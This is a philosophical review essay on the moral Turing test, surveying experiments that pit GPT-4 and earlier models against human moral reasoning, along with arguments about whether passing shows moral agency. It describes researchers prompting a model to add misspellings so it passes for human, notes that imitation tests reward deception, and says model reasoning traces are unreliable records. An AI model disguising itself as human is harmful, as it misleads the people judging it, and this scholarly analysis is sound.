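GPT-4's writing style may have won the judges over as well as given it away. Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) argued that style influenced the judges in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, take the reply to suggest that specialised vocabulary and sophisticated phrasing predispose people to see a machine as morally superior. Aharoni and his co-author Eddy Nahmias published an answer to the reply. Liew and colleagues cite both pieces for the view that wording affects how people see these systems more than the quality of the reasoning does.

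The texts about the robbery show how hard it is to separate style from content. The student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger. GPT-4 writes that he violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Readers might take "autonomy" as a second moral reason, or only as a grander way of saying that nobody should point a gun at people. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content may be difficult to separate, because readers use the words to work out what the writer means.

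Aharoni's judges read the competitors' own prose. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed using paired descriptions of actions, which would have avoided much of this problem because one person could write them all in the same flat style.

### Harder dilemmas, older models

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri deliberately changed the style in *A moral Turing test*, published in *PLOS One* in August 2026. They collected their data between February and May 2024 using two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, which are older than GPT-4. They describe the results as a snapshot of that generation and say that others should repeat the tests with newer systems.

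The researchers took sixty scenarios from the psychologist Joshua Greene's work. Some have no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In the "impersonal" dilemmas, the agent does harm at a distance, for example by diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the "personal" dilemmas, the agent does harm directly, for example by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a short justification, and the researchers ran each model thirty times on the same questions.

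Both the people and the two models accepted the sacrifice less often in the personal dilemmas, and the difference was larger for the models. Neither model was more utilitarian than the people, and davinci-003 was less utilitarian than they were in the personal dilemmas. The models' verdicts may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions, since Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabelling the options can change a model's answer.

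Another 230 people judged the answers. Each saw about 45 of them, one at a time, and said whether a human or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. They knew that humans had written some of the answers and an AI the others, and they earned a small bonus each time they identified the writer correctly. They were right 64 per cent of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was davinci-003.

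So the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to identify. It tended to repeat the question. When asked whether it was appropriate to leave an injured man by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, davinci-003 first said that it was not appropriate to leave him there, then restated the rest of the question. Judges learned to treat the word "appropriate" as a sign of a machine, a cue that could help them win the bonus but had no bearing on anyone's morals.

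The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to sound human. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple words, stay under 120 characters and occasionally misspell something, and gave it three real human answers to imitate. This made the machine harder for judges to spot. In the personal dilemmas they identified the writer correctly less than 60 per cent of the time, which was still better than chance. Turing expected the machine to use such tricks, whereas Aharoni and colleagues had not asked GPT-4 to pass for a person.

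Rewriting the answers also seemed to remove the judges' tendency to agree more with the models than with the humans in the personal dilemmas. Afterwards, they agreed with both about equally. This only weakly supports Warren and colleagues. The tendency had been statistically clear only for davinci-003, but the researchers rewrote answers from davinci-002. Cutting an argument to 120 characters also removes some of its reasons along with its polish. And in the original texts, neither length, typing errors nor use of the first person predicted whether a judge would agree.

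A simpler explanation for the preference is that judges liked davinci-003's verdicts. Its answers opposed sacrificing people by hand more often than the human writers' answers did, and most readers probably oppose it too. Agreement with the verdict makes up half of Garcia and colleagues' agreement score, so a model whose answer is against pushing someone off the footbridge will score well even if its justification is dull. They acknowledge that they did not sort the answers by moral view, which makes this explanation hard to check.

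### A professional ethicist as the opponent

Undergraduates in their first philosophy course are a fairly weak comparison group. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

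According to The Decoder, a news site that covered an early version of the paper, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. In a separate, earlier experiment, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations slightly above those of other people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism because the questions sent to The Ethicist are so difficult. Online raters may not notice what an answer has overlooked.

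Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used, including Appiah's answers. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing twenty columns published after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its advice would read like his.

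In a 2023 pilot study, readers compared two pieces of advice without knowing the source and chose the more useful one. People recruited online chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 per cent of the time, and business students chose it 51.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also recruited a panel of ethics academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Eleven members of this panel did the same comparison and chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 per cent of the time.

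Eleven experts are too few to support Meincke and colleagues' conclusion that experts find the two kinds of advice equally valuable. The confidence interval for the odds runs from 0.51 to 3.00, so a typical expert might choose the machine anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. The result for lay readers is firmer, and suggests that GPT-4's advantage does not depend entirely on a recognisable machine style. However, one sample reply may not have been enough to make the writing equally smooth, and the readers were still judging the advice and its delivery together.

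An earlier experiment by Howe and colleagues (2023) had also used professional advice columnists. Meincke and colleagues report that readers in that experiment preferred ChatGPT's advice and could not tell it from the columnists'. Aharoni's judges could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones, and Meincke and colleagues suggest that this may be because nobody had told GPT-4 to write like a human expert. If so, whether a model passes the original test depends partly on how it is prompted.

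### What happens when people think a machine wrote it

In the *PLOS One* study, judges agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. Yet in the personal dilemmas, they agreed more with answers that did come from an AI. Both results are possible because the judges often misidentified the writer. The following invented figures show how this works for 100 human answers and 100 AI answers.

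| | Judge says "human" | Judge says "AI" | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it | agrees with 46 of 70 | agrees with 12 of 30 | agrees with 58 of 100 |
| AI wrote it | agrees with 24 of 30 | agrees with 40 of 70 | agrees with 64 of 100 |
| Both together | agrees with 70 of 100 | agrees with 52 of 100 | |

The AI does better in the last column, by 64 to 58, but answers labelled "AI" do much worse in the bottom row, by 52 to 70. Judges like many of the AI's answers but attribute them to a person.

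Garcia and colleagues explain this as judges favouring their own group, humans, over AI. Their design can't rule out that judges first dislike an answer and therefore decide that a machine wrote it. Some of their evidence fits that reading. Judges disagreed more with answers that used words associated with weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", and in the rewritten texts they also took such words as a sign of AI. People seem to expect machines to reason this way, although these models did so no more than the humans did.

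To separate the two explanations, an experimenter must decide at random who learns the source. Meincke and colleagues did this in their main study, with 642 people recruited online. Readers who did not know which advice was whose chose GPT-4's 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for readers who saw the true source above each piece of advice. The advice was identical, so the label itself lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

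Before reading any advice, a third group was asked whether they would rather hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for only 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. The much higher figure for informed readers does not establish that reading the advice won people over, because the groups answered different questions. The third group said whom they would like to hear from, and the others said which advice was more useful. A person can prefer to consult a human and still think the AI's advice was better. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may account for some of the rise.

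For four of the twenty dilemmas, people who had read both answers chose the AI less often than those who had read neither. These tended to be less emotional cases, such as whether one may move other people's unattended belongings on a beach. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

### Readers of moral prose

None of these experiments let judges ask follow-up questions, as Turing's examiner could. Aharoni's judges saw only one pair of paragraphs on each case, such as the robbery or the T-shirt. No model tested was newer than GPT-4o, so none of the studies compared GPT-5 or its successors with humans.

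In one human–robot experiment, participants questioned Delphi live, either through a humanlike robot or through a web page. Delphi is a system trained to give moral verdicts, and participants rated its moral competence highly in both forms. But they knew it was a machine, so the experiment did not test whether they could tell it from a hidden person.

Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to imagine taking a moral problem to a chatbot and to rate how moral such systems are, without showing them anything a chatbot had written. Respondents who thought the systems more intelligent and likeable also thought them more moral. Neither quality was linked to seeing the systems as acting on their own intentions. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't show which impression came first, but it suggests that people's ratings of moral ability reflect a good deal of general approval.

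The experiments with texts measure how people judge moral prose. This matters because people ask chatbots for advice, and Aharoni and colleagues worry that readers who find the advice virtuous and trustworthy will follow it when it is bad. They don't conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that it can tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention, but so can criminal psychopaths. An armed robber could have written GPT-4's paragraph on why robbery is wrong, and the judges would have given it the same scores.

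## Whether behaving morally is enough for acting morally

Einar Duenger Bohn, a philosopher at the University of Agder in Norway, thinks that a test of outward performance could establish that a machine acts morally. If an armed robber could have earned GPT-4's scores, one might instead conclude that no such test could.

### Bohn's defence of the test

In 2024, Bohn defended the moral Turing test as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence can act morally, so a machine that fails may still act morally. This is sensible, because judges can spot a machine by traits irrelevant to morality, such as overusing the word "appropriate". Passing would still leave open whether anyone could sensibly blame the machine or wrong it.

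One can put the case for a behavioural sufficiency test in three steps:

1. People judge from what a nurse says and does that she acts morally, and they are usually right.
2. If a machine passes a demanding moral Turing test, judges can't tell what it says and does from what she says and does.
3. It would be arbitrary to draw a conclusion about her and refuse to draw it about the machine on the same grounds.

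Anyone who credits the nurse with acting morally should therefore credit the machine too. This argument ignores what goes on inside either of them, so nobody has to settle what moral thinking is before running the test. But the grounds for crediting them are the same only if people judge nurses purely by what they say and do. People also know that nurses grew up in families, have been hurt, and usually care when someone else is hurt.

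Bohn sees no reason to think machines have an inner life. In the University of Agder's *skeptical about conscious machines*, an article about his book on the philosophy of technology, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor's Hamlet, since the actor plays the prince without becoming him. Bohn can believe this and still defend the test, provided that acting morally doesn't require consciousness, or that no unconscious machine could ever pass. The comparison even helps him a little, because acting morally may be more like rescuing someone than like grieving. An actor who plays a grieving son isn't grieving, but an actor in costume who pulls a spectator out of a burning theatre has really rescued her.

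Proudfoot replied to Bohn the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn (2025) answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. Bohn describes the moral test as behavioural, but Proudfoot has long denied that Turing's own game was a behavioural test. If she is right, defenders of a behavioural test of morality can't rely on Turing's reasons for thinking that a pass is enough and must give their own.

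### Three readings of Turing's game

On the behaviourist reading, playing the imitation game well enough makes a machine intelligent, whatever happens inside it. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, calls this interpretation routine and finds some support for it in a 1952 radio discussion. Turing's colleague Max Newman remarked that, if he had understood the test properly, nobody could go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing didn't object.

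The philosopher James Moor proposed an inductive reading of the Turing test in 1976, in which playing the game well is good evidence of intelligence. Similarly, an examiner who has heard a student answer fifty unexpected questions has good reason to think the student understands the subject, though the student could conceivably have seen the questions beforehand.

Proudfoot rejects both readings. She starts from the last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", of Turing's 1948 report. Turing wrote there that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on its properties. He added that if we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence.

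Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022) takes this to mean that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, one whose application depends partly on how suitable observers respond to the thing. Many philosophers think that colour concepts work this way. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. The general form is

*x* is F if and only if observers O judge *x* to be F in conditions C

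and anyone who proposes a theory of this kind has to specify O and C independently. If O simply means "whichever observers are right about F", the formula is true but empty.

In Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, with no expert knowledge of machines, in an imitation game played in the actual world, on any topic. She drops the "only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might lose the game.

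She argues that the behaviourist reading makes poor sense of the game. Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly, so the experiment seems to be on the interrogator. It would be a bad indirect test of the machine, since interrogators can be gullible. A behaviourist also would not need two hidden players and a machine that tries to deceive, and could just give the machine some tasks. This last argument is weaker than her evidence from the 1948 report, because a behaviourist can explain the second player as a control. Wheeler notes that when judges meet candidates one at a time, they regularly take humans for machines, presumably because they are anxious not to let a computer fool them.

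Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but disagrees about how. He distinguishes two models of response-dependence. On what he calls the transparency model, observers' responses reveal everything there is to the property. Being funny is arguably like this, because if a joke amuses the right people, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is funny. On the reference-fixing model, the responses only settle which property people are talking about. For instance, the way things look to us might settle which property we call "red", and physicists could then discover that this property is a way of reflecting light.

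Proudfoot declines to choose between these models. Wheeler argues that the details of her analysis commit her to transparency, whereas Turing's writings fit reference-fixing better. He also thinks reference-fixing is the more defensible account of intelligence. That seems right, because if intelligence were like being funny, cognitive scientists would have nothing left to discover about it once they had collected the interrogators' judgments.

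Each reading gives a different result if the care robot passes a moral version of the game.

| Reading | What a pass would prove | Could a look inside the robot matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | The robot acts morally | No |
| Inductive | The robot probably acts morally | Yes, it could overturn the verdict |
| Response-dependent, transparency | The robot acts morally, because suitable observers find that it does | No |
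| Response-dependent, reference-fixing | The robot seems to have the property that observers respond to in moral agents | Yes, it could show what that property is, and perhaps that the robot only resembles those who have it |

The response-dependent readings also face a problem that Turing didn't. An average interrogator can judge fairly well whether someone makes sense in conversation, but average people have been wrong about morality, as when they approved of slavery. A defender could appeal instead to ideal observers, who are well informed and impartial. But if ideal observers must by definition judge moral agents correctly, the formula is empty again.

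*How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally* considers a related idea, the moral status of robots, and concludes that response-dependent accounts can't explain moral status. The accounts it criticises include Sparrow's triage test, which relies on whether people could intelligibly feel remorse towards a machine.

### Grasping what the data mean

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Bernd Carsten Stahl applies an older doubt about computers to the moral Turing test. He starts from the textbook definition of information as data with meaning. He argues that computers process data without capturing what the data mean, and that moral judgement needs this meaning.

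Any real situation has endless aspects, and an agent has to pick out the few that matter before it has any data to work on. Stahl's examples include a monkey that sees a stone as a possible weapon, and a crown, which is useful only to people who know what crowns mean. Applying a moral rule takes the same kind of understanding. A robot with a confidentiality rule has to recognise that a daughter's friendly question about tablets is a request to reveal a secret. Stahl thinks this understanding requires a physical existence and a life in the world that other people share.

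He limits his conclusion to current computers, which he expects to have trouble passing a moral Turing test. But this prediction does not count against the claim that passing is enough for acting morally. It even supports the test, since a machine that missed the point of a situation would presumably fail.

Language models have weakened the prediction, though less than it may seem. GPT-4 satisfied its judges with explanations of ten wrongs, but the researchers had described each wrong in a few words and so had already picked out what mattered. A harder test would give a robot a whole evening's conversation on the ward, with a single remark about a skipped insulin injection among talk of soup and television.

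If a machine could handle that too, a follower of Stahl might still say that it understood nothing, but the objection would no longer be about any mistake the machine makes.

### A rulebook and a very long list

John Searle gave the complaint its best-known form in 1980, and *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* treats it as the main argument against the Turing test. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him what to write in reply, based only on the shapes of the characters, and the replies are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

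Suppose the slips come from a nursing home in Beijing. A daughter asks whether her mother is taking her insulin, and the man in the room copies out characters that mean "No, call the doctor now". He may have saved a life, but he doesn't know there is a patient, so it would be strange to say he acted morally.

*Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* recommends a test based on moral dilemmas instead of everyday questions, partly because dilemmas require no specialised knowledge. This doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument, because the rulebook can cover dilemmas too.

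The usual reply to Searle is that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a nurse understands insulin although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then contain an understanding he had no access to. That sounds extravagant, but so does memorising the rulebook, which would be far too long for anyone to learn. Intuitions on either side about what it would be like to know such a book by heart probably aren't worth much.

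Ned Block imagined a machine that is harder to defend, because hardly anyone would say it understands. Its builders write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything both parties have said so far, and prints the next line. It can discuss the sleeping tablets, the insulin and any further variation as well as its builders could, but the builders did all the moral thinking when they wrote the list.

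Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of ten turns could go in 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, different ways, which is more than the number of atoms in a hundred human bodies. Turing knew such a machine was theoretically possible and discussed it with Newman in 1952. Proudfoot includes the words "in the actual world" in her version of his criterion to exclude it.

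The behaviourist reading fails even with that restriction. If doing well in conversation were logically enough for intelligence, then even an impossible machine that did well would be intelligent, but Block's machine isn't. The inductive reading still holds, because a judge in the actual world can safely assume she isn't talking to a list of 10³⁰ conversations.

She can assume this only if the conversation is long and open, though. The judges in Aharoni and colleagues' study read answers about ten acts and couldn't ask anything further. A list of ten answers copied from GPT-4 would have earned the same scores, and anyone could make one in a few minutes.

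### Doing right for the right reasons

A machine might work out the right action itself, rather than copy it from a list, and still not act for the reasons that make it right. Some philosophers oppose autonomous weapons on this ground. They imagine a soldier who enlisted because he hates the enemy's race, but who kills only enemies the laws of war allow him to kill. Sending him to fight seems wrong even if his record is perfect. They also think it would be wrong to send a sociopath who can follow the rules but is not moved by moral reasons.

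They argue that an autonomous weapon is in much the same position as the sociopath. To act for a reason, an agent has to treat some fact as counting in favour of the action. On one account this takes a belief-like attitude, and on another the fact has to seem important to the agent when it thinks about what to do. They hold that machines can't meet either condition. They don't regard the objection as absolute, and accept that it might be right to use weapons that made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

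The best reply separates what someone does from the credit they deserve for it. John Stuart Mill held that a man who saves another from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or in hope of a reward. By this standard, the racist soldier acts rightly but deserves no praise. If "acting morally" means doing what is right, the care robot can act morally without having any motives.

If acting morally means deserving credit, motives matter, but a behavioural test can sometimes expose them. The racist soldier would reveal his motive if someone he hated tried to surrender. A tester who suspects a bad motive can also use the follow-up questions in Turing's game to look for a case in which that motive leads to a different action. The sociopath is much harder to catch this way because he has no competing motive to make him act differently.

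Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo‑aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, argue that the distinction between behaving morally and acting morally makes no sense for machines. A politician who gives to the poor may do it out of goodness or for publicity. A cash machine that pays out the right amount behaves as an honest person would, but they would call it reliable rather than honest, because it can't depart from its algorithm. They compare people who think otherwise to children who call a favourite doll good. They extend this argument even to a machine that represents moral rules and applies them to new situations, because it chooses only the means to a goal that people have set.

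Choosing one's goals may not be what separates the nurse from the machine. She didn't choose the home's policy on confidentiality, or the upbringing that made her care about it. Turing also thought a learning machine could do more than its makers put into it. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise, and later added that a teacher should enjoy being surprised by a learning machine, much as one is pleased when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught him.

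Proudfoot draws a criterion for free will from these remarks. A computer acts freely if it appears to be the ultimate source of its actions to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience. This criterion would matter a good deal for whether machines can be responsible, but it seems too easy to meet. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the machine, and a machine shouldn't become freer just because its teacher knows less about it. Turing would probably have answered that teachers are just as ignorant about children.

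### Moral zombies and other minds

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but feels nothing. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are a kind of moral zombie. Sison and Redín cite her when they discuss machines that might reason about ethics without being conscious.

According to Véliz, nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it is to inflict it. A care robot may rank "avoid causing pain" above "answer relatives' questions", but for the robot these would only be items on a list with numerical weights. She holds that something that can't feel can't value anything, and therefore can't act for moral reasons.

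The example of a male midwife, who responds well to labour pain he has never had, does little to show that a moral agent can do without feeling, because he has felt other pain, such as toothache. It is more useful to ask what the feeling is for. If a moral agent needs it to notice what hurts people and give that enough weight, a machine might do both by other means, and its behaviour would show whether it had succeeded. If feeling is necessary for its own sake, no behavioural test can check for it, because a zombie, which feels nothing, behaves exactly as a person would. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, considers whether moral agency requires consciousness at all. A philosopher who thinks it doesn't can accept that robots feel nothing and still call some of them moral agents.

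Nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts or feelings. Turing made this point in 1950 against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it actually felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would leave each of us unable to tell whether anybody else thinks. People usually avoid the argument by adopting the polite convention that everyone does.

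In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher defends a similar approach to moral patients, which he calls behavioural equivalence. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings that people already recognise as moral patients, people should recognise it as one too. Henry Shevlin has instead proposed cognitive equivalence, which requires the robot's mind to work like the minds of those beings. Turing's reply to Jefferson supports Danaher's approach only if behaviour is all the evidence anyone has of other people's minds.

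We have more than behavior to go on when we judge other people. Each of us knows what it is like to feel pity, and knows that other people have the same kind of brain and learned the word "cruel" in much the same way, often after being cruel to a sibling. A language model learned the word from what people had written, so its fluency, unlike a person's, can be explained without supposing that it has felt or valued anything. Still, Turing's reply shows that it is unreasonable to demand certainty about machines when nobody has it about other people.

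### Offenders who know right from wrong

Psychopaths are a useful test case because they are human and learned their moral vocabulary as other people do, yet many behave very badly. Psychologists have often tested them with a task that Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel introduced in 1978, which asks people to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with permission.

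In the 1990s James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But they treated both as moral wrongs, and offenders who want to make a good impression might well answer that way whatever they believe.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl designed a version of the task that makes this strategy useless. (Eyal Aharoni later led the GPT-4 experiment, which used the same distinction.) They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group outside prison. Participants had to sort a set of wrongs into the two kinds, knowing that exactly half belonged to each. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the wrongs.

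Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that researchers have taken mixed findings of this kind to reflect "a puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour.

*Psychopaths and blame* objects that the task is easier for participants who know how many acts belong to each kind. It reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in responses, and suggests that intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use moral language. It also points out that prisoners with higher scores on the affective part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers traits such as callousness, did worse. A sample of 109 is also too small to exclude a modest overall effect, since even a correlation of exactly zero between total psychopathy and performance would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.19.

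Still, a prisoner who classifies wrongs correctly by noticing how other people talk does roughly what sceptics think language models do. Aharoni and colleagues make this comparison, borrowing an old description of psychopaths as people who "know the words but not the music". Such a prisoner could pass a moral Turing test with questions as easy as these. The judges would learn that he knows which acts people call immoral, but very little about whether he would commit them.

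A tester can learn more by also asking people what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered dilemmas and said both whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would take the utilitarian option, such as sacrificing one person to save several, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show what the students would actually do, but a tester who asked only what was acceptable would have missed the difference in their answers.

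The subject of a moral question also matters. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others, although earlier studies with standard dilemmas had often found no impairment. The researchers attribute this difference to the standard dilemmas, which they say test abstract principles that people can apply without being troubled by anyone's distress.

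*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some participants judged what they personally found acceptable and others judged what society would find acceptable. Psychopathic traits seemed to be linked both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's. When a language model produces a judgment that something is wrong, a tester should want to know whether the judgment reflects the model's own standards or society's. A model trained on what people write could plausibly describe society's standards very well without having any of its own.

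Psychopaths may still be moral agents, and courts regularly convict them of acting wrongly. Their ability to pass a test of moral knowledge may even be part of why it is reasonable to hold them responsible. But good answers don't show that moral considerations motivate a psychopath, and they can't show it for a machine either.

### Evidence of moral agency, or the thing itself

*Interrogating artificial agency* compares someone who judges agency by behaviour to a field biologist, who watches an animal and asks whether she understands it better by distinguishing what it does from what merely happens to it. Someone who studies a system's internal architecture is more like a physiologist. The biologist can use behaviour as evidence of agency without believing that agency consists in behaviour, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without believing that the rash is the disease.

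A defender of the moral Turing test who says that passing is "sufficient" for moral agency could mean that it is enough evidence to justify believing that a machine acts morally. The defender could also be making the much stronger claim that moral agency consists in behaving as the test requires, so any machine that passes does act morally.

Probability makes the difference precise. Let M mean that a candidate acts for moral reasons, and P that it passes the test. Bayes' theorem gives

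odds of M after a pass = odds of M before × Pr(P | M) / Pr(P | not M)

so a pass is strong evidence only if candidates that don't act for moral reasons rarely pass. Suppose the odds are even at the start. On an easy test that 90 per cent of moral candidates pass and 80 per cent of the others pass too, the fraction is 0.9/0.8, and a pass raises the probability of M only from 50 to 53 per cent. On a searching test that 80 per cent of moral candidates pass and only 4 per cent of the others do, the fraction is 20, and the probability rises to about 95 per cent.

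The figures are invented, but they show why the sorting task would be a poor test. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well on it as those with low ones, so a good score hardly changes the odds. The same pass may also be weaker evidence for a language model than for a nurse, because training on human moral conversation could raise the pass rate of machines that don't act for moral reasons. If 40 per cent of those machines passed the searching test, a pass would bring the probability of M to only 67 per cent.

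If moral agency consists only in behaving in the required way, these calculations are pointless, because any candidate that behaves that way is a moral agent by definition. Pr(P | not M) is then zero, as long as the test measures the behaviour properly. Block's machine is a serious problem for this view, because it behaves flawlessly but only looks up its responses. The racist soldier is also a problem, at least if acting morally requires good motives.

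*When is any agent a moral agent?* defines a moral agent as one that it is appropriate to hold responsible, and looks for conceptual preconditions rather than what it calls a litmus test. Behaviour could still be evidence that an agent meets those preconditions.

Suppose the care robot passes a long and searching test, and a technician then finds that it gets its answers from a woman in a call centre. Someone who took the pass as evidence of moral agency can withdraw the verdict and credit the woman, but someone who thinks moral agency consists in the behaviour has to explain why the robot wasn't a moral agent even though it behaved impeccably throughout.

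## Checking the reasons behind the behaviour

A technician who opens the care robot and finds that it is connected to a call centre has learned something that no judge could learn from its answers. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that anyone certifying a robot should routinely examine how it makes decisions. They think imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals, even if the judges compare actions instead of conversation.

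### What imitation rewards

A machine does well at imitation by seeming to be something it isn't, so the test encourages deception. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, simple words and spelling mistakes made a machine harder to spot without making it any more moral.

A robot can also pass an imitation test despite poor reasoning. A judge who sees only its answer about the sleeping tablets will approve of it, even if it deflects every question.

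Arnold and Scheutz's remaining complaint is that a robot can pass the test while behaving worse than it could. A care robot could check a new prescription against the resident's current medications in under a second, at any hour. A tired nurse might miss a dangerous combination, and a robot that only has to match the nurse can miss it too and still pass.

Testers could deal with some of this by changing the test. The comparative version doesn't require the machine to pass for human, so deliberate spelling mistakes wouldn't help it, though making its conduct sound kinder than it was still would. Testers could also set the pass mark above the human's score. But no pass mark will reveal bad reasoning that happens to produce good answers in all the cases tested.

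### Reading a robot's norms

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers would build the robot so that its decisions come from norms it represents explicitly, and an inspector would check that this process reliably determines what the robot does.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a case that shows what could be inspected. A robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It has the goal of keeping the patient's pain low and an obligation to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would do no harm, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

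In one of the simple designs Scheutz considers, the robot has a list of impermissible actions. It takes the actions available in its situation, removes those on the list, and performs the most useful of the rest. Suppose, to fill in the details, that a designer gives the robot two norms:

- Give no medication without consulting the supervisor.
- Never leave a patient in severe pain when a safe painkiller is to hand.

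These norms forbid different actions depending on whether the pain is severe, whether the painkiller is safe, and whether the supervisor can be reached. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 situations, which an inspector can check in a few minutes. Seven cause no trouble. In the eighth, the pain is severe, the painkiller is safe and the supervisor can't be reached, so the norms forbid both giving the drug and withholding it. With no permissible action left, the robot does nothing, which is also forbidden.

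Someone who only watched the robot at work might never discover this problem, because the connection might not fail during the trial. The inspector finds it before anyone is in pain. She can ask for another rule, which might let the robot give one safe dose if nobody answers but require it to report the dose once the connection is back. She can then check the eight situations again.

Scheutz doubts that patches like this will help much. He also considers giving the robot a single measure of usefulness that includes moral costs, but points out that it might then leave a badly wounded person on the ground and call for help because carrying them would use too much energy. He would rather have the robot reason about obligations, norms and values, and be able to justify breaking a rule, as a human carer might justify the painkiller to the supervisor afterwards. An inspector could read these norms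 too, but she would need software to search them for conflicts, because every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible situations, and thirty facts give more than a billion.

### Whose norms, and where to find them

Verification can show that a robot follows its norms, but not that the norms are good. A nursing home that wanted to avoid complaints could install a norm against telling relatives anything, and an inspector could confirm that the robot obeyed it. Somebody therefore has to approve the norms, and Bentham's followers will disagree with Kant's about them, just as they would about the robot's answers. But because the norms are written down, a resident's family can read them and object to them, which they couldn't do with the moral opinions of 200 anonymous judges.

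The robot also has to apply the words in its norms. To detect "severe pain", it might rely on a program trained to recognise facial expressions. The inspector can confirm that the robot acts correctly whenever this program reports severe pain, but still not know whether the program would detect it in someone with Parkinson's disease, whose face may hardly move. Scheutz leaves such problems of perception aside, but the first question on his list of those that robot designers still have to answer is how to detect a morally charged situation.

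This problem applies to the whole of a language model. Training produces billions of numerical weights, none of which is a readable norm. A manufacturer can give the model a written list of norms, but the list doesn't show that the model will follow it. Engineers can also put a readable rule-checker between the model and the medicine cabinet, though something still has to supply the checker with a description of the situation. Researchers can trace part of what happens inside a network, but they can't yet extract its norms. As of 2026, a model's written reasoning isn't a dependable record of how it decided either. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the AI ethics research group MINT Lab, reports that models give more duty-based reasons when they reason before answering and more consequence-based ones when they explain themselves afterwards.

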